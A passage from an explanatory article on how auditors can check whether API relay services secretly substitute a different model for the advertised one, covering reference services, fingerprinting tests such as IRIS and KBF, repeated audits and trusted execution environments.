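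Prompts that resemble ordinary user requests don't obviously look like tests, but the relay may still detect the account that sends them. An auditor that uses the model for real work can test it with its own unpublished requests, spread over its normal traffic, so that the prompts match at least one customer's ordinary inputs.

### Finding a reference

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require the auditor to run a copy of the advertised model, so they work only for models with published weights. For a closed model, the auditor can use the official service as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did in their audit of relays. The MMD test and IRIS can work this way because they need only text. The auditor should query both services during the same period and with the same settings, or an official update could look like substitution.

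*KBF* also uses the official service. Its questions are about numerical facts at the edge of what the advertised model knows, because most models know common facts and even the reference answers very obscure ones inconsistently. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost about $0.67. The low cost matters because a relay that passes today can switch models tomorrow, so the auditor has to repeat the audit, with fresh questions each time in case the relay has learned the old ones.

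If the official service is unavailable too, the auditor can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This detects a change but can't show that the model was genuine to begin with. The auditor can also compare several providers, but a difference between them doesn't show which one is right. IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that advertised the same open model, and some of those differences probably came from quantisation or other software choices.

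A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify what software and model they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the relay, and the relay has to agree to install the system.
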